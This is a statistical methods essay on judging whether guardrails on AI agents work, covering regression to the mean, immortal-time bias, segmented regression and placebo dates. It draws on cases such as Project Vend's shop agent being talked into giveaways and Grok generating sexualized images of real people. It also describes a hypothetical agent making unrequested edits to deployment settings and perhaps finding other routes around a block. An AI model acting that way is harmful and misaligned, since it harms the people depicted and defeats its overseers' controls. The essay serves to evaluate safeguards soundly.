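Deng froze the agent's instructions, tools and skill templates for all eight days, which rules out some of the most likely alternative explanations. Regression to the mean remains possible, because the rules came from an analysis of 92 earlier tasks and Deng doesn't state whether those overlap with the 101 in the baseline or why deployment fell on 31 March. Deng acknowledges that the design can't exclude changes in tasks or users and recommends a randomized test. The improvement in success is weak evidence that Governor helps. The fall in token use is large enough to be more interesting, but a baseline of two or three full weeks would have made it much easier to interpret.

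### Sorting tasks by whether the measure fired

Deng also divides the 246 later tasks by whether any rule triggered a warning. The agent succeeded in 96.4% of the 193 tasks with a warning and 86.8% of the 53 without one, and Deng lists the high success rate of the warned tasks as a key finding. However, the tasks with a warning averaged 16.3 steps and those without averaged 5.6. An agent that fails on its fourth step, for example, can't trigger a warning about twelve exploratory steps in a row.

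Epidemiologists call this immortal-time bias. *Immortal-time bias in older vs younger age groups* explains it using cancer treatment. Treatment rarely starts on the day of diagnosis, so patients count as treated only if they live until it begins. Those who die while waiting count as untreated, which makes the treatment seem to prolong life even if it is useless.

The bias can easily be as large as the gap in Deng's data. Suppose the example agent gets a warning at its twelfth step and the warning has no effect. Out of 100 tasks, 60 reach the twelfth step, and 2 of those fail. The other 40 end sooner, and 8 of those fail. The success rate is 97% for tasks with the warning and 80% for tasks without it.

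Deng recognizes that the unwarned failures tend to happen in the first few steps, before any rule applies, but doesn't conclude that this undermines the comparison. The results for individual rules show the problem. Deng disabled a rule meant to stop tasks that had run for twelve steps or more, because long tasks turned out to succeed more often than average. The paper still lists 43 tasks for that rule, with a success rate of 100%. The rule can't have caused those successes if it was already off, and if it was on for some of them, every task listed for a rule that Deng judged to be mistaken succeeded.

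The direction of the bias depends on what triggers the measure. In the running example, the second-model review runs only when the agent is about to alter something. Tasks in which the agent only answers a question never trigger the review and can't include an out-of-scope change. Reviewed tasks would therefore have a higher failure rate than unreviewed ones, and the review would look harmful.

*Identifying and avoiding design related biases in observational studies* (2026) traces immortal time to sorting cases by information that becomes available only after follow-up begins. Comparing all tasks before the launch with all tasks after it avoids this, because a task's date is known when it starts. Deng could also have run Governor's rules over the logs of the 101 baseline tasks to find those that would have triggered a warning. Comparing these with the 193 tasks that did receive one, and following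 each task from the moment it met the rule's condition, would at least match long tasks with long tasks.

### Rules written after mistakes

Some teams add a measure after every mistake. *Self-Improving AI Coding Agents Through Accumulated Behavioral Rules* (Aggarwal and Ghalaty, 2026) describes a group of coding agents that work on a platform of more than 35 services. Whenever a reviewer's comment identified a kind of error that might recur, an engineer wrote a rule against it in a file that the agents load at the start of each session. The file grew from 5 behavioral rules to 18 over four weeks. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked nine kinds of error and counted the later sessions in which each could have recurred. There were 74 of these "session-exposures" in total, and none of the errors recurred.

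Each error had about eight sessions in which to recur. Even without a rule, an error with a 5% chance of appearing in any session would not appear in eight sessions with probability $0.95^8$, or 66%. Most of the nine individual records therefore provide very little evidence of whether a rule worked.

Together they look stronger than they are. At a 5% recurrence rate, the chance of no recurrence in 74 exposures is only 2% ($0.95^{74}$), but the 74 exposures all come from the same 11 sessions, with one session counted up to nine times. Only four of the 11 were code generation, and an agent investigating an outage rarely writes new code in which it could mishandle a network connection. If the exposures divide in the same proportion, about 27 were real opportunities, and the chance of no recurrence at the same rate is 25%.

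The choice of errors also favors the rules. Aggarwal and Ghalaty tracked errors that somebody had just seen, which makes regression to the mean especially strong. An agent prone to 100 kinds of mistake, each with a 2% chance of appearing in a given session, will make about six kinds in the first three sessions. If the team writes a rule for each and the rules do nothing, there is still a 38% chance that none of the six mistakes reappears in the next eight sessions. Meanwhile, the agent keeps making other mistakes at the same rate, and the team writes rules for those.

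A fairer test would be to search older code for each kind of error, exclude the incident that prompted the rule, and use the remaining errors as the baseline. This would properly test a rule only if its error was common in the older code, because eight clean sessions would be expected for a rare error even without the rule.

The second piece of evidence is that 14% of comments in 36 reviews of code changes concerned mechanical correctness or style. Aggarwal and Ghalaty interpret this as a shift toward discussing design, but they report no such breakdown from before the rules, only reviewers' impressions. They acknowledge that they had no control group, decline to calculate p-values, and propose running agents with and without the rules on the same queue of tasks. It's quite plausible that the rules work, since a model that reads "never do X" will usually do X less, but the 74 exposures add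 little evidence for this.

### Failures that change form

A before-and-after comparison can measure a real drop in one kind of failure and miss a rise in another. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is an example. In the first phase, a Claude model nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's office and lost money, partly because staff talked it into discounts and free items. For the second phase, Anthropic added another AI agent as Claudius's "CEO", which set targets and had to approve financial decisions.

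After the CEO arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and in both cases the business lost the revenue entirely. The CEO also approved Claudius's requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them.

Anthropic reports these changes as proportions, so the net effect on the shop's income is unclear. Suppose the shop had been giving up \$100 in discounts, \$100 in free items, \$50 in refunds and \$50 in store credits each month, or \$300 in all. After the changes, the amounts would be \$20, \$50, \$150 and \$100, or \$320 in all. A team that tracked only discounts and free items would have recorded a 65% improvement even though the total had risen.

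The comparison can't show how much of this was due to the CEO. Anthropic also replaced Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, rewrote Claudius's instructions, and gave it a customer database, a web browser and an inventory system that showed what each item had cost. Anthropic acknowledges that the two phases aren't clearly separated. It credits better instructions with reducing unwise discounts and adds that customers had begun to tire of asking for them, so the 80% drop has at least three possible causes. Anthropic judged that the CEO wasn't much help and that the shop may have started to make money despite it.

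Even without these complications, a short follow-up could have been misleading. Anthropic reports that during the first phase, Claudius announced it would eliminate discount codes after an employee questioned them, but was offering them again within days. A comparison that covered only the days in between would have shown complete success.

Connecticut had a similar problem. Speeding fell as a share of recorded traffic violations after the crackdown, which Campbell and Ross thought was mostly due to slower driving. But they acknowledged that the harsh penalty might have led police and prosecutors to overlook minor speeding or charge it as something else. Convictions for driving on a suspended license, previously almost unknown, came to account for 4 to 6% of all suspensions.

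The remedy is to define the outcome as the harm itself, however the agent causes it. If the example team counts only the out-of-scope commands that the review inspects, it will miss an out-of-scope change that the agent puts into a script for an engineer to run later. A better outcome to measure is any unrequested difference in the files and systems at the end of a task. The team should settle that definition before it sees the results, because with enough outcomes to choose from it can nearly always find one that improved.

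### Start dates chosen by the outcome

Launching a measure after a bad week makes the start date depend on the outcome, and the same problem can arise in the analysis. Suppose the example team spends several weeks adjusting the reviewer's instructions, then decides that the review was "properly working" from the first week with a failure rate below 6%. That choice guarantees that every earlier week has a failure rate of at least 6% and that the first week of the "after" period is below 6%.

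If the review has no effect and weekly readings are independent, the weeks before the start date average 8.9%. The starting week averages 4.6% and later weeks average 8%, so the first four weeks of the "after" period average 7.2%. The team would find a 1.7-point improvement that came from how it defined the start date.

Statisticians call a date that depends on the data so far a stopping time. Splitting a before-and-after comparison at such a date can bias it, and this bias was central to a 2026 dispute over whether language models make scientists more productive. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers posted 36% to 60% more papers, depending on the archive, after they adopted such models. The study dated each researcher's adoption to the first month in which a detector flagged one of their abstracts as written with a model's help.

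Renault, Bergeaud and Bosquet (2026), in *Comment on Scientific production in the era of large language models*, showed that this rule produces an increase from nothing. Suppose a researcher posts $\mu$ papers a month on average, with the monthly numbers following a Poisson distribution (the usual model for counts of independent events), and the detector flags each paper with probability $p$. The month before the first flag contains only unflagged papers, and those average $\mu(1-p)$. Months after the first flag have no such restriction and average $\mu$. On the logarithmic scale that the study used, the apparent effect is

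$$\log\frac{\mu}{\mu(1-p)} = -\log(1-p)$$

If the detector flags one paper in five, output seems to rise by 25%, even if the flags are random. The apparent rise is even larger in the month of the first flag, because a researcher who posts many papers in a month is more likely to be flagged.

In simulations with no true effect, a standard test found a positive effect 99.8% of the time with this dating rule and 4.9% with random dates. Renault and colleagues then reconstructed the study from public records and found an increase of roughly 43%. When they instead dated "adoption" from the first abstract containing the word "data", "paper" or "find", the increase was about 45%.

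In their reply, *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity*, Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2026) accept that the bias exists but argue that it is too small to explain their result. Because the size of the bias depends on how often papers are flagged, they compared their detector with random flags set to the same rate. The detector still gave a result about 13% higher. They also used separate periods to identify adopters and to measure output. They counted researchers as adopters if the detector flagged them in 2023, then compared those researchers' output in the first half of 2024 with that in the first half of 2022. Output rose by 17%, while the same procedure on data from before ChatGPT gave a change of −1%.

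The reply shows convincingly that some association remains after removing the bias, although it looks much smaller than the original estimates. Kusumegi and colleagues don't claim that the association is causal, since researchers who were becoming more productive anyway may have been the most eager to try the new tools.

A team with one agent can avoid the problem more easily because it knows when it switched the measure on. It should take the start date from the change log. If the review needs a few weeks to adjust, the team can decide beforehand how many weeks to leave out.

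### Choosing the start date and the baseline

The simplest protection against regression to the mean is to fix the start date before seeing the readings around it. The example team might decide in March that the review will begin on the first Monday in May. The weeks before that Monday are then as likely to be good as bad.

A long baseline reduces the effect of any single bad week and shows how much the rate varies on its own. Under the assumptions above, the standard error is 1.6 points for the average of four weekly readings and 0.7 for the average of 26. With 26 weeks before and four after, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points, so a real three-point improvement could easily be mistaken for noise. With 26 weeks on each side, it falls to about 1.0. A long baseline therefore can't make up for a short follow-up. However, half a year is long enough for the agent's model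 and its users to change.

Deciding whether to act from several readings instead of one also reduces the problem, as Linden recommends for selecting patients. It helps less for an agent, because averaging cancels sampling error, but some of the drop comes from real bad spells that fade on their own. For the example agent, a four-week average as unusual as a single 14% week would be 11.9%, and the expected reading for the following week would be 9.4%. The spurious drop shrinks from 4 points to 2.5.

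Often the bad week has already happened when the team decides to act. The team might then reasonably leave that week out of the baseline and use the earlier ones, at least to some extent. *Combined bias suppression in single-arm therapy studies* describes patients who enroll when their symptoms peak. It argues that the rise before enrollment and the fall after it should be equally large if the pattern of fluctuation stays the same, and so it uses severity three months before enrollment as the truer baseline. By the same reasoning, the month before the example agent's bad week should have about the same average as the month after it.

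That symmetry no longer holds if the team acts after the *first* week above some limit, because all the earlier weeks were then below it. With a limit of 10% and independent readings, those weeks average 7.1% instead of 8%. Keeping the bad week in a short baseline makes the review look more effective than it is, and dropping it makes the review look less effective than it is.

A fresh baseline avoids both errors. After the bad week, the team keeps grading without the review, ignores the first two weeks, uses the next four as the baseline, and then switches the review on as planned. Only about 0.2 points of spurious improvement would remain. *Considerations for Issues of Regression to the Mean and Contextual Effects* similarly suggests repeated assessments before treatment in pain trials, which give a better picture of a patient who arrives during a flare.

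If the review would cut the failure rate from 8% to 5%, delaying it for six weeks would allow about 63 additional out-of-scope changes. That may be acceptable when the changes are easy to reverse. If one of them could delete a customer's data, the team should switch the review on at once and accept that the comparison with the bad week can't show whether the review works.

### When a plain comparison is enough

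Regression to the mean matters little when an effect is large enough. Glasziou, Chalmers and colleagues (2007), in *When are randomised trials unnecessary?*, collected historical examples of medical treatments whose benefits were obvious without a trial. They found that confidence in an effect depends on how large it is relative to the condition's normal variation and how quickly it appears. In the examples they examined closely, outcome rates with and without treatment often differed by a factor of more than ten, which is very unlikely to result from bias.

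The review in the running example falls well short of that. A change from 8% to 5% is a factor of 1.6, and three points is only 1.2 standard deviations of the weekly readings, so the rate varies that much without the review. A drop to 0.8% would be stronger evidence. If the rate had stayed between 3% and 13% for six months, then fell below 1% in the first week of the review and remained there for a month, regression to the mean would be a poor explanation, because it brings readings back toward 8%, not far below it. The team would still need to confirm that nothing else changed that week and that the graders were still counting the same things.

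A measure that blocks an action can meet this standard. Suppose the example agent has made about five unrequested edits a week to the deployment settings for half a year, and the team removes its permission to write to those files. The edits stop within the hour, and the system log records the agent's refused attempts. Those refusals are direct evidence of edits that would otherwise have gone through, which a comparison of weekly averages can't provide. The team can be confident that the block works on those files, but it still has to check whether the agent now changes the same settings by another route.

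## Interrupted time series

An interrupted time series projects the level and trend of earlier readings forward and compares the projection with the readings after a change made on a known date. A before-and-after comparison uses only the average for each period. If the example agent's failure rate was already falling when the team switched on the second-model review, comparing averages would count that decline as an effect of the review, whereas the projection accounts for it. Campbell and Ross used this approach informally when they placed Connecticut's 1956 road deaths in a nine-year series. A regression also estimates the size of the difference between the projected and observed readings, and the uncertainty of that estimate.

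### Fitting the model by hand

The standard model, called segmented regression, fits one straight line before the change and another after it:

$$Y(t) = b_0 + b_1 t + b_2 D(t) + b_3 (t-T) D(t) + e(t)$$

Here $Y(t)$ is the reading in week $t$, $T$ is the first week with the review on, and $D(t)$ is 0 before week $T$ and 1 from then on. The first line is at $b_0$ in week 0 and changes by $b_1$ a week. The coefficient $b_2$ is the change in level at week $T$, which is the second line's starting value minus the value the first line would have had that week. The coefficient $b_3$ is the change in slope, and $e(t)$ is the difference between the reading and the line in week $t$.

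The estimated effect in week $t$ of the review is therefore $b_2 + b_3(t-T)$. The average over $n$ reviewed weeks, $b_2 + b_3(n-1)/2$, estimates $\tau$ for those weeks.

Suppose the team has ten weekly readings, rounded to whole percentages, and the review starts in week 6.

| Week | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review | off | off | off | off | off | on | on | on | on | on |
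| Failure rate (%) | 10 | 9 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 6 | 5 |

Each period has its own level and slope, so least squares gives the same result as fitting two separate lines. The slope of a line is the sum of each reading times its distance from the middle week, divided by the sum of the squared distances. For weeks 1 to 5 that is

$$b_1 = \frac{(-2)(10) + (-1)(9) + (0)(6) + (1)(9) + (2)(6)}{4+1+0+1+4} = \frac{-8}{10} = -0.8$$

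The line passes through the average, 8%, at week 3, so $b_0 = 8 + 3 \times 0.8 = 10.4$. The same calculation for weeks 6 to 10 gives a slope of 0, so the second line is flat at 5%. The first line, extended to week 6, reaches $10.4 - 6 \times 0.8 = 5.6$. The change in level is therefore $b_2 = 5 - 5.6 = -0.6$ points and the change in slope is $b_3 = 0 - (-0.8) = 0.8$ points a week. The average effect over the five reviewed weeks is $-0.6 + 0.8 \times 2 = +1.0$ points, which would mean the review made the agent slightly worse.

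A plain comparison of the same readings shows a drop from 8% to 5%, with p = 0.017 if the weeks are independent. A model that allows a change in level but keeps one slope throughout gives a drop of 1.0 point. The three estimates differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the failure rate would have done without the review. The plain comparison assumes it would have stayed at 8%, while the full model assumes it would have kept falling by 0.8 points a week, reaching zero in week 13.

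Ten readings are too few to show which assumption is better. The residuals, the gaps between the readings and the fitted lines, have a standard deviation of about 1.5 points, and the 95% interval for the change in level runs from −5.4 to +4.2. More readings would help, but estimating a trend takes many more of them because a fitted line is much less certain at its end than in its middle. With $n$ independent readings of variance $s^2$ on each side, the difference between two averages has variance $2s^2/n$, while the change in level has variance of about $8s^2/n$, so its standard error is about twice as large.

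For the example agent, with 26 weeks of data both before and after the review was introduced, the standard error is about 1.0 percentage point for the difference between averages and, under the same assumptions, about 1.9 points for the change in level. If the review really cut the failure rate by three points, the estimated change in level would be statistically significant only about a third of the time.

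The $(t-T)$ in the model is easy to get wrong. *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions* (Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini, 2016), a widely used tutorial, first printed a plain $t$ there, and a *Corrigendum* (2020) replaced it. With a plain $t$, $b_2$ becomes the gap between the two lines at week 0, long before the review existed. For these ten readings, that gap would be $5 - 10.4 = -5.4$ points, which would badly mislead a team that took it for the immediate effect.

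### What the projection assumes

The central assumption is that the earlier trend would have continued without the review and that nothing else changed in week $T$. The team can look for other changes in its change log, but it can't directly check whether the trend would have continued, because it has no readings without the review after week $T$.

A launch prompted by a bad week distorts the estimate even more here than in a plain comparison. If the week 5 reading were 14% instead of 6%, the baseline average would rise by only 1.6 points, but the trend line would now slope upward and reach 12% in week 6, moving the estimated change in level from −0.6 to −7.0 points. This happens because the last reading before the launch has four times as much weight in the projection as in the average. A trend line therefore doesn't correct for regression to the mean, and the team still needs a launch date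 that doesn't depend on recent readings.

Lopez Bernal and colleagues advise deciding beforehand what form the effect should take if the measure works. The effect might be an immediate change in level, a gradual change in slope, both, a change after a delay, or a temporary change. Their worked example is Italy's ban on smoking in public places, which began on 10 January 2005. Earlier medical evidence suggested that the acute risks of passive smoking disappear quickly, so the original researchers predicted an immediate drop in hospital admissions for acute coronary events and no change in slope. The 59 months of data showed an 11% drop in admissions.

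The case suits the method because the law set a clear start date and the outcome responds quickly. Lung cancer would have been a poor outcome to measure because it takes years to develop. Even so, Lopez Bernal and colleagues point out that Italian hospitals had been gradually adopting a new diagnostic test since 2000. Such a test can change the number of recorded admissions, much as a new grader can change the number of failures recorded for an agent.

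The second-model review blocks commands from its first day, so the natural prediction is an immediate change in level. A slower change could follow as the codebase gets cleaner or as the agent finds ways around the reviewer. The team should write down which of these it expects. Otherwise it can choose among −3.0, −1.0 and +1.0 after seeing all three, and most teams would be tempted to choose −3.0.

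### Correlated errors

Ordinary least squares treats each week's error as independent of the others. When bad weeks cluster, its estimates remain unbiased but its standard errors are too small. Analysts commonly correct for this in three ways.

**Prais-Winsten** assumes that each error carries over a fixed share $\phi$ of the previous one:

$$e(t) = \phi\, e(t-1) + \eta(t)$$

where the $\eta(t)$ are independent. The analyst fits the ordinary regression, estimates $\phi$ from its residuals, and subtracts $\phi$ times the previous week's value from every reading and every predictor. The error left in $Y(t) - \phi Y(t-1)$ is just $\eta(t)$, so ordinary regression works on the transformed data. The first week has no predecessor, so the method multiplies its values by $\sqrt{1-\phi^2}$ to give its error the same variance as the others.

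**Newey-West** keeps the ordinary estimates and recalculates only their standard errors, using the observed correlation between residuals up to a chosen number of weeks apart.

**ARIMA** models let each error depend on several earlier errors and random shocks. The analyst usually tries several versions and keeps the one that fits best.

*In praise of Prais-Winsten* (Bottomley, Ooko and colleagues, 2023) simulated series of 20 to 300 readings under 20 patterns of autocorrelation and counted how often each method's 95% interval contained the true effect. With 50 readings or fewer, Prais-Winsten intervals contained it 88.0% of the time, ordinary least squares 84.3%, ARIMA-type models 80.8% and Newey-West 74.3%. A useless measure would therefore appear to have an effect in about one Newey-West analysis in four, instead of one in twenty. Fitting the exact error model that had generated the data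 did worst, at 65.2%, because short series contain too little information to estimate its three correlation parameters well.

Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, ran 10,000 simulations in each of 800 scenarios, using series of 6 to 100 readings. Every method underestimated autocorrelation in short series. With fewer than 12 readings, the methods that correct for autocorrelation did so poorly that ordinary least squares, which makes no correction, had better confidence interval coverage. For longer series, they prefer restricted maximum likelihood because it estimates autocorrelation with less bias.

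They also warn against correcting for autocorrelation only when a test detects it. The usual test, Durbin-Watson, detected a true correlation of 0.2 in only 7% of series with 48 readings, and one of 0.8 in only 26% of series with 24 readings.

The choice of statistical method can change the conclusion. Turner and colleagues reanalyzed a study of whether cleaning hospital rooms with dilute bleach reduced infections. The study had ten monthly readings before the change and 24 after. All the methods estimated a similar immediate drop, between 0.37 and 0.44 infections per thousand patient-days, but the p-values ranged from 0.002 to 0.095. Newey-West, the least reliable of the standard methods in Bottomley and colleagues' short series, gave the smallest p-value. *Comparison of six statistical methods for interrupted time series studies* (Turner, Karahalios and colleagues, 2021) analyzed 190 published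 series and found that statistical significance differed between two methods in 4% to 25% of them, depending on the pair.

With a year of weekly readings, the example team could reasonably use Prais-Winsten or restricted maximum likelihood, as long as it chooses before seeing the results. With ten readings, it should use ordinary least squares and treat the interval as too narrow.

Models for counts can also understate the noise because a Poisson model assumes that the variance of a count equals its average. The usual model for proportions makes a similar assumption. The example agent's weekly readings have a standard deviation of 2.47 points, while sampling error alone would give 1.45. A regression that allowed only for sampling error would therefore give standard errors that are too small by a factor of 1.7, even before considering autocorrelation. The standard remedy is to scale up the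 standard errors to match the observed spread. In the smoking-ban example, this widened the range for the estimated reduction from 8–14% to 5–16%.

### Cycles and transition periods

A team that uses daily readings can add a separate term for each day of the week, so that the model compares Mondays with Mondays. Whole-week readings achieve the same thing with less effort. Longer cycles are harder to adjust for. Bottomley and colleagues, whose example is childhood pneumonia admissions in Kenya, handle the seasons with a term for each calendar month. They could estimate those terms because they had 155 months of data. With one year of readings, each month occurs only once, so the example team can't separate a December slowdown from the effect of a review that started in December.

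Lopez Bernal and colleagues note that seasonal terms explain most of the autocorrelation in many health series. Seasonal terms are less likely to do this for an agent, because its bad spells often come from things like a messy refactoring and don't recur seasonally.

The Kenyan analysis also shows how to exclude a transition period. The country introduced a pneumonia vaccine between January and March 2011, and the model gives those three months their own term so that they don't affect the estimate for later months. The model has another term for strikes by health workers, and the example team could add one for an urgent fix recorded in its change log.

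If engineers will spend the first two weeks adjusting the reviewer's instructions, the team can exclude those weeks in the same way. The projection then has to extend further past the baseline. In the ten-week example, projecting to week 8 instead of week 6 would increase its standard error by more than half. Excluding a short transition period, fixed beforehand, is usually worth the loss of precision when the baseline is long, but not when it is five weeks.

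### A control series

If something else changes when the measure launches, the best protection is a second series that the other change would affect but the measure can't. *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes* (Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) provides an example. Change.org, a petition website, began testing an AI writing tool on some users in the United States, Britain and Canada in April 2023. It gave everyone in those countries access in October, about ten weeks before Australia got the tool.

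The preregistered analysis included an interrupted time series, with the start of testing as the dated change. In the three countries with the tool, the trend in petition length and vocabulary turned upward, with much less change in Australia, where nobody had the tool. The trend in outcomes, measured as the share of petitions that attracted a comment or ten signatures, also turned slightly upward in the three countries, but it did so in Australia too. Without Australia as a comparison, researchers could easily have credited the tool with making petitions more successful.

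The main analysis excluded the test period and compared the ten weeks after the full launch with the period before testing. Relative to Australia, the median petition became 55 words longer, and the share reaching ten signatures fell by 4.7 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 7.7). The comparison with Australia therefore supported the apparent effect on length but undermined the one on signatures. With a single control country, any event that affected only Australia would look like an effect of the tool. A weighted mix of Australia, New Zealand and India gave similar results, so such an event is less likely to explain them.

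A team with one agent has no separate comparison group, but it may have a second outcome that can serve as a control. In some tasks, the example agent only answers a question and runs no command that the review would inspect. A new model version, different users or stricter graders should change the share of those answers that contain an error, but the review should hardly affect it.

Suppose out-of-scope changes fall from 8% to 5% while errors in answers, the control series, fall from 12% to 10.5%. If both series would have fallen by the same number of points without the review, out-of-scope changes would have reached 6.5% anyway, and the effect of the review is −1.5 points. If they would have fallen in proportion, the rate would have reached 7%, and the effect is −2.0 points. The team should use the baseline weeks to check whether the two series move together, and whether they do so by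 equal points or in proportion. Subtracting a control that doesn't follow the main series adds noise. When the two are equally variable, the difference is less noisy than the main series only if their correlation exceeds 0.5.

### Placebo dates

A team can also run its whole analysis as if the measure had started on a date when nothing relevant happened. If the analysis finds an effect there, something is wrong with the statistical model.

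In *Did ChatGPT or Copilot use alter the style of internet news headlines?*, Brogly and McElroy (2025) found such a problem. They measured 175 features of grammar and content, such as the frequency of pronouns or dates, in 451 million headlines and links published between September 2016 and June 2023. They tested whether the trend in each feature changed after the release of ChatGPT or Microsoft's Copilot.

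Of the 175 features, 104 seemed to respond to ChatGPT or Copilot. But 91 of those also "changed" after the release of GPT-1, GPT-2 or GPT-3, which the public hardly used, or after the announcement of Gopher, a DeepMind model that never had a public website. These earlier models can't plausibly have altered the world's headlines, so Brogly and McElroy had to discard the 91 features and kept only 13. At the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce about nine false effects among 175 features at each date.

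The model was probably too simple for nearly seven years of news. Topics and websites come and go, so the trend will depart from a straight line somewhere for reasons unrelated to AI, and with 708 daily readings even a small departure is statistically significant. The regressions also did not correct for autocorrelation, as Brogly and McElroy acknowledge.

They treat the 13 remaining features as possible effects of ChatGPT or Copilot, and conclude that any influence on headlines was limited. Even that may claim too much, because their results appear to mark seven of the 13 as significant after either GPT-3 or Gopher. When an analysis produces false effects this often, passing one or two placebo dates doesn't make the remaining results trustworthy. It is better to improve the model until placebo dates produce effects about as rarely as they should.

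One agent's history offers few placebo dates. If the example team has 26 weeks of baseline and its analysis needs eight weeks on each side of a date, it can test 11 dates. Even if the measure had no effect and the dates were independent, the real launch would show the largest drop of the 12 about 8% of the time by chance, and the windows around these dates overlap heavily. Placebo dates are therefore much better at exposing a bad model than at proving that a measure works.

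### Grok's image restrictions

In January 2026 the social network X restricted what its chatbot Grok would do with images, and several groups measured its output before and after the change. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, has an account on X that alters images on request and posts the results publicly. In late December, huge numbers of users began asking it to undress women and children in photographs.

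*Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), a New York Times article submitted to Congress, gives counts of all the images Grok posted. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (AI Forensics, 2026) gives the share of sampled images that showed people in minimal attire.

| Date | Event or measurement |
|---|---|
| 22–30 December | Grok posts 311,762 images, about 35,000 a day |
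| 25 December–1 January | About half of 20,000 sampled images show people in minimal attire |
| 31 December | Musk shares an image by Grok of himself in a bikini |
| 31 December–8 January | Grok posts over 4.4 million images, about 490,000 a day |
| 8 January | X limits image creation to paying users |
| 13–14 January | The share showing minimal attire is below 10% |
| 14 January | X announces a block on images of real people in revealing clothing |

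AI Forensics says the fall in the share from a half to under a tenth suggests that X had introduced some safeguards. The fall is hard to attribute to the announced block, because the second sample ended on the day X announced it. X may have started blocking such requests earlier, but then the announcement is the wrong date for $T$. The paywall fits the timing better.

Even with daily readings, it would be hard to separate the effects of the two changes, because X made them six days apart. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* also describes a further block on generated images in countries where they are illegal. A regression would have to estimate the paywall's effect from the few days before the next restriction, while regulators were opening investigations and the publicity was changing what users asked for.

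X also acted at the peak of a viral trend. Daily output had risen fourteenfold after Musk's post, and a trend like that normally fades by itself. A straight line through the rising days would project more growth and greatly exaggerate the paywall's effect. If the share was still a half on 8 January, requests for these images would have had to halve roughly every 42 hours, with other requests constant, for the share to reach 10% by 13–14 January without any restriction. A decline that fast is not impossible for an internet craze.

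The two samples can't settle this because they don't show whether the share was already falling before 8 January, dropped that day, or fell steadily afterward. Sampling error is a smaller concern, at only about a third of a percentage point for 20,000 images.

A share also doesn't show how the total changed. If output had stayed at 490,000 images a day, 10% would still be 49,000 a day, more than all the images Grok had been posting daily before 31 December. Conger and colleagues report that output fell substantially after the paywall, so the actual number was lower. A paywall also changes who is making requests, and the share may always have been different among paying users.

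The best evidence of the later block's effect is how Grok responded to requests. Conger and colleagues report that after X announced the block, Grok largely ignored requests to put women in bikinis. Like the coding agent's refused attempts to edit deployment settings, these ignored requests show the restriction acting while users were still asking for the images. They also report that Grok still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits, so some of the abuse may have changed form.

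Some users may also have moved elsewhere. The restrictions on X did not cover Grok's own website and app, where AI Forensics found that users could still generate far more explicit images, including full nudity. Nobody outside the company could count the images people made there privately. If users who met a refusal on X went to the app, the series for X would show a large improvement while total harm fell by less or rose. The effect on publicly posted images is still worth knowing because public posting is a large part of the harm, but it is a different estimand from the effect on all images.

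Later data can't extend the series. *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) sampled about 50,000 conversations on X in which Grok generated an image between 19 February and 27 March. About 3% produced a sexualized image of a real person without consent, and such images appeared throughout the period, so the abuse had not ended. But the 3% covers only conversations in which a user asked for such an image and Grok complied, while AI Forensics counted minimal attire of any kind, so the change from "under 10%" to 3% isn't evidence of further improvement. The true figure may also be higher than 3%. The images in another 1,436 conversations, nearly as many as the 1,500 or so confirmed cases, were no longer available, possibly because X or the users had deleted them.

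The other early figures are also based on different definitions. The Times estimated that at least 41% of Grok's images in the first days of January were sexualized images of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that 65% were sexualized images of people of any sex or age. Bloomberg's *Musk’s Grok AI Generated Thousands of Undressed Images Per Hour* (2026) reports about 6,700 suggestive or "nudifying" images an hour during one day. A single curve joining these figures would mostly show changes in the definition.

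A better series would have sampled 400 images a day from 25 December to 31 January, using one definition throughout. That is 15,200 images, fewer than in AI Forensics' first sample alone. Each daily share would have had a standard error of at most 2.5 percentage points, small enough to show whether a fall from 50% began before, on or after the day of the paywall. The series still couldn't have separated the effects of restrictions introduced within a few days of each other.

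### Guardrails on agents

Very few published time series cover the introduction of a guardrail on an AI agent. The closest is *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026), one developer's record of 118 failures by AI coding agents, nearly all between 4 September and 15 October 2026. It notes whether each kind of failure happened again after a fix. The largest class, which the developer calls drift, kept returning after new checks were added, so at least some of the fixes didn't hold.

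The ledger is too sparse for segmented regression. It covers six weeks and ten categories of failure, with about two failures per category per week. Some fixes also have almost no follow-up. On 14 October, one day before the main period ended, the developer stopped a background program from updating files while agents were working, which had caused conflicts. The categories are also partly a matter of judgment, since categorizing the same failures twice gave the same category only 73% of the time.

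Gutierrez Public Lab's *Guardrail effectiveness audit ships* (2026), a developer's public log from May, describes an attempt to apply the method. An automated "ITS pipeline" covered 771 agent sessions, 123 interventions and 150 kinds of failure, but had no data for 140 of those kinds. The log illustrates how the method is used in practice and is not evidence that the guardrails work. Such missing data is probably common, because teams add rules against whatever went wrong most recently, as this developer admits doing, and seldom record how often each problem occurred beforehand.

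The log lists a "100% reduction" for guardrails that combine a hard block with a written rule. Its example is an email tool problem that went from five occurrences to none. If the guardrail did nothing and the agent used the tool equally often before and after it was added, all five would fall in the earlier period one time in 32. That calculation is too favorable to the guardrail, because the developer presumably added it in response to those five failures. The four attempts that the block stopped are more convincing, since they show that the agent was still trying.

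Another guardrail in the log protects databases. Recorded failures rose from zero to 0.05 after it was introduced. The developer attributes the rise to the guardrail exposing a problem that had gone unnoticed. That is plausible, but a segmented regression on those records would make the guardrail appear harmful.

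## Reversals and randomized n-of-1 crossover trials

Before-and-after comparisons and interrupted time series usually depend on a single change, so something else that happened at the same time could also explain the result. If the team switches the second-model review on, then off, then on again, any other explanation has to fit all three changes.

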